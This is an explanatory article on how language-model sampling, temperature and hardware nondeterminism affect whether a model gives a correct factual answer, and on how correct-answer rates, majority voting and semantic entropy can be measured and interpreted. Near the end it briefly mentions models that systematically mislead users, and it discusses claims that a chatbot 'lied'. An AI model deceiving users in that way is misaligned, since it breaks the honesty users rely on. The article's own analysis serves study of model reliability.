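# Does an AI know an answer it gives only some of the time? Sampling randomness and claims that a model knew the truth

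## Why does a language model answer the same question differently each time?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The software normally picks each piece partly at random, so the same question in the same words can get different replies. Usually only the wording differs, but sometimes the facts do too, and one user gets the right date or dosage while another gets a wrong one. A user who complains that the chatbot lied is assuming that the model knew the right answer, but it is not obvious what knowing means for a system that gives the right answer only some of the time.

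### From a prompt to a reply

Engineers call the pieces tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart step by step. The model's input is all the text so far: the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and whatever part of the reply already exists. From this it computes one score for every token on the list. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

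$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable token. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service system has four candidates for its next token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent.

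Up to this point the process is arithmetic, and it gives identical results under identical conditions. The decoder, the software that picks the token, introduces chance. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and selects the token whose stretch of the line contains the number. In the example, a random number of 0.30 selects looking up the customer's order, and 0.70 selects escalating the case. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. A whole reply produced this way is one sample.

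The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called the seed. Anyone who controls the seed, the model, the input and the numerical conditions can reproduce a sample exactly, but ordinary users control almost none of these.

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw can change the rest of the reply. With a factual question, a single token may decide whether the reply is true. A blog post, *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, gives an example. A 2016 survey put Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the old figure of 1,622. When the blogger gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the start of a sentence about the mountain's height, the model assigned a probability of 75.29 percent to "611" as the token after "1," and 23.68 percent to "622". The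 later GPT-4o assigned 99.3 percent to the right figure and 0.7 percent to the outdated one. The blogger then ran that prompt 500 times at temperature 1, and 494 replies gave 1,611 while six gave 1,622. A probability of 0.7 percent predicts three or four wrong replies in 500, so six is within normal random variation. Both models are now several generations old, but current models still generate text by the same procedure.

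### What temperature does

Hydari and Iqbal recompute their four probabilities at three temperatures, leaving the scores alone:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, and a high one narrows them. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

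Temperature does not change which token is most probable at a given step, and it gives the model no information. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) collected repeated ratings from a model at temperature 1.0, a setting researchers often expect to produce human-like variety, but the model gave the top rating on every trial with the word "only". Sweeping the temperature from 0.0 to 2.0 on some of the items, with 20 samples per item at each setting, hardly changed the responses, because nearly all the probability was on one response. When a model's answers to a factual question do vary, its probabilities were already divided among different answers, and the temperature affects how often the less likely ones appear. The share of correct answers therefore means little unless the temperature is also reported.

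### Reasoning adds more draws

Many current models generate a chain of reasoning before the answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this chain is a token sequence like any other, so sampling can make two runs reason differently without any hidden mechanism for choosing between lines of thought. The chain adds random draws, each of which is another chance for runs to diverge. If, for example, the most likely token had a probability of 99.9 percent at every step, a sampled reply of 100 tokens would contain only the most likely tokens about 90 percent of the time, but a chain of 1,000 tokens would do so only about 37 percent of the time.

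Most of these departures are harmless. For *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, the experimenter sent the same prompt twice to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the temperature at 0. Both runs reached the same correct value, though the derivations differed token by token. This shows that the reasoning can vary while the answer stays the same, but two runs are very weak evidence of how often that happens. Setting the temperature to 0 also did not make the output repeatable, and DeepSeek's documentation warns that the setting has no effect on this model.

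Users often cannot see a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot switch that model's reasoning off, and the interface returns the reasoning blocks empty by default. If an error in the reasoning led to a false answer, the user may never have received the text containing the error.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

On some recent models, people outside the company can't use greedy decoding (temperature 0) to look for the model's one real answer. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. It also says that on earlier models temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs".

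The best-known measurement of the problem is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

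The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the post's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting the two large numbers first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. Other people's requests therefore slightly change the scores for one's own question, and where two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can reverse which one scores higher.

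Engineers had commonly blamed the variation on parallel chips finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, and every result matched to the last bit. When the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased a server's time for one job from 26 seconds to 42. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation for the variation, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted commercial services currently don't guarantee identical output.

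How much this matters for facts is less clear. The first split in the Feynman replies was between two true statements, since Queens is part of New York City. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, while at 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. Those figures count differences in wording, even when the texts state the same fact. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by using only multiple-choice questions, where an answer is a single letter and any change is easy to see.

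Rounding also has effects at higher temperatures because it shifts the probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) stresses. A bigger problem for anyone trying to reconstruct a particular reply months later is that the model may have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that companies may release a new version under an old name without announcing it, and that OpenAI supplies a system fingerprint to help developers track such changes.

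### One question, asked 100 times

Suppose an investigator asks a model the same factual question 100 times, with the same wording and settings, each time in a new conversation. The question has one right answer, and nothing in the prompt invites a false one. The model answers correctly 60 times in case A and 95 times in case B. In both cases, a user had earlier asked the question once and received a false answer, and now claims that the model knew the truth but said something else.

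The claim that a system knew the answer is either true or false, but the investigator's evidence is a number between 0 and 100. A complaint about a mistake requires a false answer and perhaps some carelessness by the provider, and what the system knew hardly matters. An accusation of lying depends on what the system knew, because a speaker who believes a false statement is mistaken rather than lying, even if the harm is the same. Ninety-five correct replies help a user who alleges a lie, but they also help a provider show that it took reasonable care.

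Many people will say the model knew the answer in case B, because it nearly always gets this right. Some researchers make a similar assumption. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) kept only test questions that a model answered correctly at temperature 0, on the ground that the model then "demonstrably possesses the required knowledge". Case A can pass that test as easily as case B. If the reply depends on one token and the right token has a 60 percent probability, greedy decoding, which is used at temperature 0, picks it every time. The mountain is a more suggestive example. In one conversation, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its height as 1,611 metres and explained that a newer survey had replaced the figure of 1,622. Asked elsewhere for a table of the highest points in each Australian state, it gave 1,622.

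The opposite view is that nobody should speak of knowledge at all, because the decoder picked the false answer by a random draw and picked the correct ones the same way. Fastowski and colleagues' results give this view some support too. They raised the temperature in steps up to 2.0, asked each question ten times per setting, and found that accuracy fell in all five models they tested. In their view, a fact that a model gets right only at temperature 0 is not stably embedded in it. The blogger's experiments with the mountain also lend support. When the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" came before the question, GPT-4o went from 99.3 percent on the right height to 67.9 percent on the wrong one.

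Sampling differs from drawing lots because training sets the odds. A lottery over four-digit heights would not have landed on 1,611 in 494 of 500 tries, and GPT-4o's six wrong replies all gave the same outdated figure that was circulating on the web. But the high rate of correct answers doesn't settle the user's claim, which is about a single reply that may have come from the same odds as the correct ones. The lie also can't have happened in the draw itself, because the random-number generator has no information about mountains or anything else. If the system knew anything, that knowledge must be in the probabilities or the computation behind them.

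## What does the share of correct answers measure?

An outsider usually can't see a model's probabilities, so the investigator with 100 replies has to estimate them from the share that are correct. This share, the correct-answer rate, depends on the model but also on the temperature, the wording of the question, the number of plausible wrong answers and the person or program marking the replies, so it can change while the model stays the same.

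### One model at five temperatures

The arithmetic is simplest when the answer is a single token and only a few answers have any real chance of appearing. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This is the softmax formula with probabilities in place of scores. Suppose that in case A the right answer has a probability of 60 percent and a single wrong answer has the other 40. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.36 and 0.16, and the right answer's share of their total is 69 percent. The table gives the results at other temperatures for cases A and B and two further examples. The column headings show the probabilities at temperature 1.

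| Temperature | Right 60%, one wrong answer at 40% | Right 95%, one wrong answer at 5% | Right 40%, twelve wrong answers at 5% each | Right 40%, one wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% | 84% | 31% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 81% | 19% | 45% |

Case A's rate ranges from 55 to 100 percent, although the model is the same in every row. If the investigator had measured 60 percent at temperature 0.2, the rate at temperature 1 would be about 52 percent. If the investigator had measured 60 percent at temperature 2, the rate at temperature 1 would be about 69 percent.

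In the last two columns, the right answer has a probability of 40 percent. Greedy decoding always picks it when there are twelve wrong answers at 5 percent each, but never when there is one wrong answer at 60 percent. A majority vote over many samples would give the same results. A perfect record at temperature 0 therefore means only that no single wrong answer was more probable than the right one. Raising the temperature to 2 moves the two 40 percent rates in opposite directions, so converting a rate from one temperature to another requires knowing how the wrong answers are distributed.

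For replies of more than one token the formula is only approximate, because the software applies the temperature to each token and not to the reply as a whole. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens its reply in one of two ways. It uses the first opening 60 percent of the time, and then gives the right answer in 40 percent of cases. It uses the second opening 40 percent of the time, and then gives the right answer in 90 percent of cases. The overall rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 60 percent, as in case A. But greedy decoding always takes the first opening and then gives the wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.5 the rate is 52 percent, where the formula would give 69. A reasoning model can make thousands of such choices before it answers, and they can't be reconstructed from the final rate, so the only way to learn the rate at another setting is to sample again.

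### How much temperature matters in practice

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured such curves for individual questions. They gave four open models problems in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. Either the model was always right at temperature 0 and its success rate fell as the temperature rose, or it was always wrong at 0, improved up to some best temperature and then got worse. Many questions that a model missed at 0 were easy and had a best temperature barely above 0, so a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong answer. If a correct one-token answer loses to another token under greedy decoding, that other token stays more probable at every temperature, so randomness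 can't raise the success rate above 50 percent. The success rate for a longer reply, like the one with two openings, can exceed 50 percent.

None of those tasks tested memory for facts, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did, with 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, reference works and websites differ on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model got full marks for giving both documented answers. In one experiment, the researchers ran four open models at temperatures 0 and 1 with everything else fixed. The share of replies with full marks differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between the two temperatures.

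Temperature can matter for a single question even when it hardly changes the average score. If half the questions on a test look like the first column of the table and half like the last, the average score is 50 percent at every temperature. But at temperature 0 the model gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. A user's complaint concerns one question, so a stable average doesn't show how much temperature affected that answer.

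The share of correct answers also depends on which questions are chosen. Fastowski and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right at temperature 0, so the rate could not rise at higher temperatures, and any question that the model misses at 0 but often gets right at 0.5 was excluded. Their results are more useful for comparing kinds of fact. At higher temperatures, the model tended to stay correct most often on numbers and places, and least often on people's names. The researchers suspect that this is because a name usually takes more tokens, and the model can make a mistake at each one.

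Temperature also affects some models more than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that ministral-3's success rate fell from 54 percent at temperature 0 to 42 percent at temperature 1, while two Gemma 4 models barely changed. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on questions about documents supplied with the prompt. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in only about 60 percent of cases. For the six models Roig compares in detail, accuracy varied by one to four percentage points across temperatures from 0 to 1.

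Above the usual settings, the losses can be much larger. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on 50 ten-option multiple-choice questions and 50 school maths problems. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. The models that lost most produced text that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. Wrong answers did not become more common. In three of those six models, the replies that reached an answer at 1.3 were about as accurate as those from greedy decoding. Most of the fall therefore seems to have little to do with what the models had learned. Low temperatures can cause similar trouble. Roig found that endless loops were up to 48 times as common at a temperature of 0 as at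 1.

### Which setting counts

Fastowski and colleagues regard temperature 1 as the setting that reveals a model's "true knowledge representation", because the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged there. This is a sensible convention for comparing models, but a claim about a false answer that a chatbot gave at 0.7 needs the rate of correct answers at 0.7. La Rosa found that common defaults run from 0.6 to 1.0, though the company Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models.

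Sampling filters also affect the share of correct answers. For several open models, Pan and colleagues followed recommended settings that include a top-p of 0.95. If the right token has a probability of 96 percent, this filter removes every other token, so the model would score 100 percent instead of the 96 percent it would score without the filter.

Some models besides the recent Claude ones also have a fixed temperature. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default of 1. An error message at least alerts the investigator. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that a temperature set for Claude Opus 4.7 "will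 be ignored". Someone who set it to 0 there could easily report the rate at the default temperature as the rate at 0.

### Guessing

Sixty percent correct is a poor result on a yes/no question and an impressive one on a question about a stranger's birthday. Test theory, the statistical study of exams, has a simple way to express the difference. In the know-or-guess model, a test-taker knows the answer with probability $k$ and otherwise picks evenly among $m$ options, so the correct-answer rate $r$ is

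$$r = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = \frac{r - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

The guessing baseline, $1/m$, is the rate of correct answers that a system with no information would reach by guessing among $m$ options. On a yes/no question the baseline is 50 percent, so a rate of 60 percent corresponds to knowing the answer 20 percent of the time. The same 60 percent rate corresponds to knowing the answer 56 percent of the time on a ten-option question, where the baseline is 10 percent, and about 60 percent of the time on a birthday question with 365 options, where the baseline is about 0.3 percent.

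The correction assumes that an uninformed system guesses each answer equally often, but a model may not. A model that answers yes whenever it has no information will score 100 percent on every question whose answer is yes. An investigator can check for this by asking the question both ways. A model that has learned the height of Mount Bartle Frere should answer no when asked whether the mountain is higher than 1,615 metres, and yes when asked whether it is lower.

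The chance of guessing correctly also depends on which options are counted. A mountain could have thousands of possible heights, but only two were in wide circulation for this one. A model that had picked up both figures, with no information about which was current, would be right half the time. If the user claims the model knew 1,622 metres was out of date, the fair baseline is 50 percent.

The phrase "knowing it 20 percent of the time" can also mislead. In an exam, $k$ can stand for the share of questions to which a student knows the answer. Here the investigator asks one question repeatedly, and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change between tries. If the answer is one token long, the model computes practically the same probabilities every time, so it can't have known the answer on some tries and guessed on others. In that case $k$ only measures how far the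 rate of correct answers lies above guessing. The phrase makes more literal sense for a reasoning model, because one chain of reasoning may reach the relevant fact and another may miss it.

The formula also fails below the baseline. A rate of 40 percent on a yes/no question gives a $k$ of minus 20 percent, which is impossible. The cause of such a low rate is something in the model's training or prompt that pulls it towards the wrong answer, not a lack of information.

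### Ten replies or a hundred

The investigator's 100 replies are themselves a random sample, so the rate is an estimate. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95 percent of the time over many repetitions. For $n$ replies with an observed rate $\hat r$, the Wilson interval, a standard choice, is

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

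| Correct replies | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |

A hundred replies are enough to tell case A from case B, because the intervals are far apart. Ten show much less, since even ten correct replies in a row are compatible with a model that gets the question wrong a quarter of the time. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many replies. When the share of correct replies is near 60 percent, about 370 replies give an estimate within five percentage points either way, and the 1,500 that Orly and colleagues typically drew give one within about two and a half.

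Researchers often draw only a few replies per question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew eight at temperature 1. Because they covered 2,150 facts and thirteen models, much of the sampling error averages out in their overall percentages. It doesn't average out for a single question, where five correct replies out of eight are compatible with a true rate of correct answers anywhere from 31 to 86 percent.

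The intervals are valid only if the replies are independent. They aren't independent if the chatbot carries over memories from earlier conversations, or if the service stores its reply to a repeated question and sends it again. The intervals also account only for random variation from sampling, and a larger sample won't correct a badly worded question or a marking error.

### Marking the replies

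The rate depends on whether replies that give no answer are counted. If 60 replies are right, 10 are wrong and 30 say that the model doesn't know, the rate is 60 percent of all replies but 86 percent of those that give an answer. Calderon and colleagues use the second method, dividing the correct replies by the correct and incorrect ones. They leave out replies that are only partly right or that nobody can assess, which made up less than 5 percent of their data. Pan and colleagues count a reply that fails to generate as a failure. In programming tests, Orly and colleagues, like many others, count a problem as solved if at least one of several tries succeeds. With five tries, a model with a 60 percent rate passes that test 99 percent of the time.

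Someone then has to decide which replies are right. Large studies use another language model for this, and Pan and colleagues checked theirs, GPT-5.6 Sol, against three graduate students. The judge gave the same mark as the students on 90 to 93 percent of replies, depending on which model had written them. Its average share of full marks was 1.4 points off, because most of its errors cancelled out. On a single question, they may not. If a judge errs at random on 8 percent of replies, a true rate of 95 percent is measured as 88 percent, and a true rate of 60 percent as 58 percent. If it misreads a phrase that the model uses every time, it can get all 100 replies wrong. In a dispute over a single answer, a person should read the replies, since 100 short ones take only a few minutes.

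Simple grading rules can also misjudge replies. Fastowski and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so a reply that mentioned it only to reject it would count as correct. If a maths reply had no clear final answer, La Rosa's program, like the standard tool it follows, took the last number in the text as the answer. It therefore marked incoherent replies to maths problems as wrong answers, while it counted similar replies to multiple-choice questions as no answer.

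An incomplete answer key can also lower the share of correct answers. Sources give both 1817 and 1818 as the birth year of Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist. If the key listed only one, a model that alternates between the two would be scored as right half the time. In the main test by Pan and colleagues, the best of 32 models gave both documented answers on 52 percent of questions and just one on nearly all the rest.

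### The question, the instructions and the version

Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in two phrasings and in both directions. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models did worse on these reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list. A single question can therefore give a low rate for a fact that the model gets right in another form. Rewording often matters less. Pan and colleagues compared questions that named a person or thing with questions that only described it. Across eight models, the average difference was 0.65 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, though the difference on any single question could be larger.

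The system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, can also change the rate, though users rarely see it. Pan and colleagues told their models to list every value they recalled if sources disagreed, and to admit ignorance "rather than guessing". Calderon and colleagues asked for a bare answer. Asking for a bare answer probably produces more guesses, some of them correct, so two careful research teams could measure different rates for the same model.

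More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of full marks by 14 percentage points in the tests by Pan and colleagues, though it slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Companies change the default amount of reasoning between versions. Anthropic says the default effort level, which sets how much the model reasons, was "high" on Claude Opus 5 and is "medium" on Opus 5.5. The newer model also tends to reason more at any given level. An investigator who reruns an old question on the new version is therefore measuring a different system, even if the request is identical.

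The software that runs the model can matter too. Roig found that switching between chips from two makers usually changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which invented answers to 14 percent of unanswerable questions on one set of servers and to 6 to 8 percent on another. Roig suspects the servers were running different versions of the same software.

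Anyone who reports a correct-answer rate should therefore also give:

- the exact question, the system prompt and any earlier text in the conversation;
- the model's full version name, the date, the product or interface, and whether the model could search the web;
- the temperature, any top-k or top-p filter, the reasoning effort and the length limit, or a note that the company sets these and doesn't disclose them;
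- the number of replies, with separate counts of right, wrong, unanswered and cut-off ones, and a confidence interval;
- who or what marked the replies, and the answers they accepted;
- the guessing baseline, and the options it assumes.

A user who complains about an old reply from a consumer chatbot may not have most of this information, because the company holds the system prompt and the settings. The investigator can still test several plausible settings and report the range of results. In case A, with a one-token answer, the rate would fall from 69 to 60 percent as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.

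## What do self-consistency and semantic entropy show about what a model knows?

The correct-answer rate doesn't show what the wrong replies were. In case A, the 40 wrong replies out of 100 could all give the same answer or 40 different ones. Researchers use the distribution of answers in two main ways. Self-consistency samples many replies and takes the most common answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Neither needs an answer key, so both are attractive as tests of what a model knows.

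### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the vote for multi-step reasoning problems. They showed each model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 replies to each problem and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM got 56.5 percent right with a single greedy reply and 74.4 percent with the vote. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 went from 60.1 to 78.0 percent.

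In one problem, a 60-mile bike trip has two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between them. PaLM's greedy reply subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled replies used different calculations and both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues suggest that different lines of correct reasoning reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do.

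The gains were smaller on questions that depend more on facts. PaLM's score rose from 28.9 to 33.8 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from 79.0 to 80.7 percent on a test of common sense. These models date from 2022, and a model that already solves nearly every problem on a test gains little from a vote.

The arithmetic is easy to work out if a question has only two possible answers and the samples are independent. If each reply is right with probability $r$, the chance that most of $n$ replies are right, for an odd $n$, is

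$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one reply is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 95% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting tends to select the answer a model gives most often, whether it is right or wrong. With two possible answers, a vote over 101 samples is almost always right if the model answers correctly 60 percent of the time, and almost always wrong if it answers correctly 40 percent of the time.

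With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30 percent of the time but whose wrong answers vary. If the other 70 percent is spread evenly over 70 wrong answers, then in 101 samples the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong one gets about one. The guide also says that accuracy improves steadily with more samples, but that is true only where the right answer is the most common one.

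When the answer is a single token, a vote over many samples gives the same result as greedy decoding. Voting is useful when a reply contains many random choices before the answer. The model with two openings in the last section is always wrong under greedy decoding, but a vote of 101 samples would give the right answer 98 percent of the time.

### The single reply and the poll

The user in case A received one reply from a model that is right 60 percent of the time. If the wrong replies all agree, an investigator who polls the same model 101 times and takes the majority answer will be right 98 percent of the time. Both methods use the same weights, so it isn't obvious which success rate should decide whether the model "knows" the answer.

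The case for crediting the model with knowledge is that a poll adds no information. It involves no retraining or hints, and only shows which answer the model already made most probable. On this view, the model knew the answer, but the product failed to give it in four replies out of ten.

The reliability of a majority vote over a model's answers depends partly on the number of samples. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 50.1 percent of the time, the majority of a million samples will be right about 98 percent of the time. On another question, the model might favour the wrong answer just as slightly, and the majority would then be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Repeated sampling therefore shows which answer the model favours on a question, but not whether the answers it favours are usually correct. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, used the same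 arithmetic to argue that a large jury can be more reliable than any of its members. The comparison with a jury fails for a model because jurors can each notice something different in the evidence, while the samples all come from one distribution.

A vote also counts every right answer equally, however the model reached it. When Wang and colleagues asked PaLM whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, the greedy reply was yes. Sampled replies correctly said that Albany, New York, is larger, but one of them cited population figures that the researchers note were not exactly right.

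When a user complains about a particular reply, it makes sense to evaluate the system they used. If a company's chatbot samples several replies and votes before answering, its success rate should be measured on the voted answers. If it doesn't, a 98 percent success rate from voting describes a product the user never had, though it may help to show that the company could have offered a more reliable one.

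### Semantic entropy step by step

Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed low agreement as a sign that a model doesn't know the answer. Agreement is easy to count when the answers are numbers but harder when they are in words, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning.

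Semantic entropy was designed for this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the best-known version in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1 and sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes these judgements. It sees the question along with the answers, so it can match the single word "Paris" to a full sentence. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

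The last step is a calculation. If $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The result is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups. The main version computes $p_c$ from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples as $p_c$, so it works for a chatbot that returns only text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

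They tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, four on factual topics and one on maths. For each question they also generated an answer at temperature 0.1, marked it right or wrong, and checked whether the wrong answers came with higher entropy. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations.

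The grouping step also introduces errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged them as unreliable, although both were correct.

### What the spread leaves out

The formula does not take into account which answer is right. The table gives entropy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats.

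| How the replies divide | Share correct | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All give the right answer | 100% | 0 |
| Right answer 95%, one wrong answer 5% | 95% | 0.20 |
| Right answer 60%, one wrong answer 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Right answer 60%, forty wrong answers at 1% each | 60% | 2.15 |
| Right answer 40%, one wrong answer 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Right answer 5%, one wrong answer 95% | 5% | 0.20 |
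| All give the same wrong answer | 0% | 0 |

In the third row, the right answer contributes −0.6 × ln 0.6, or 0.31, to the entropy, and the wrong one contributes 0.37. In the fourth row, the right answer again contributes 0.31, but each of the forty errors adds about 0.046, or 1.84 in all. The fifth row swaps the right and wrong answers of the third and has the same entropy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also has the same entropy as one that is always right.

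The two rows with 60 percent correct are the bigger problem for reading high entropy as ignorance. The row with scattered errors has three times the entropy of the other, but it is much better evidence that the model has learned something, because random guessing would be correct about 2 percent of the time with its 41 candidates and 50 percent of the time with the other row's two.

Two research teams with a member in common, Yarin Gal of Oxford, interpret this kind of variation in opposite ways. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets, which sometimes names the right protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, and attribute them to a lack of knowledge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal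 and colleagues (2026) would call the same error a "semantic illusion", because they treat knowledge as accessible if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting gets the right answer out of the model without adding information. They use "confabulation" only for errors that persist through every variation they try.

The model's alternation between G12C and G12D can't settle this disagreement. If its training connects only these two targets with the drug, a guess has a 50 percent chance of being right, as it did with the two heights of Mount Bartle Frere, so one correct reply could be luck. Whether a 60/40 split amounts to a degree of belief is a separate question.

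Small samples also distort the entropy estimate. In the case with forty scattered errors, ten samples will typically contain six right answers and four different wrong ones, which gives an entropy of 1.23 instead of 2.15. In case B, all ten samples will be correct about 60 percent of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero even though the user received a false answer. Semantic entropy is measured for the question, not for any one reply, so it is the same whether the user got a right answer or a wrong one.

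An investigator with an answer key can do better by reporting how many replies gave each distinct answer. Readers can then calculate the rate of correct answers, the most common answer and the entropy from these counts.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover consistent errors learned from bad training data, or cases where a model systematically misleads the user. Later work has tried to find out how much the method leaves out.

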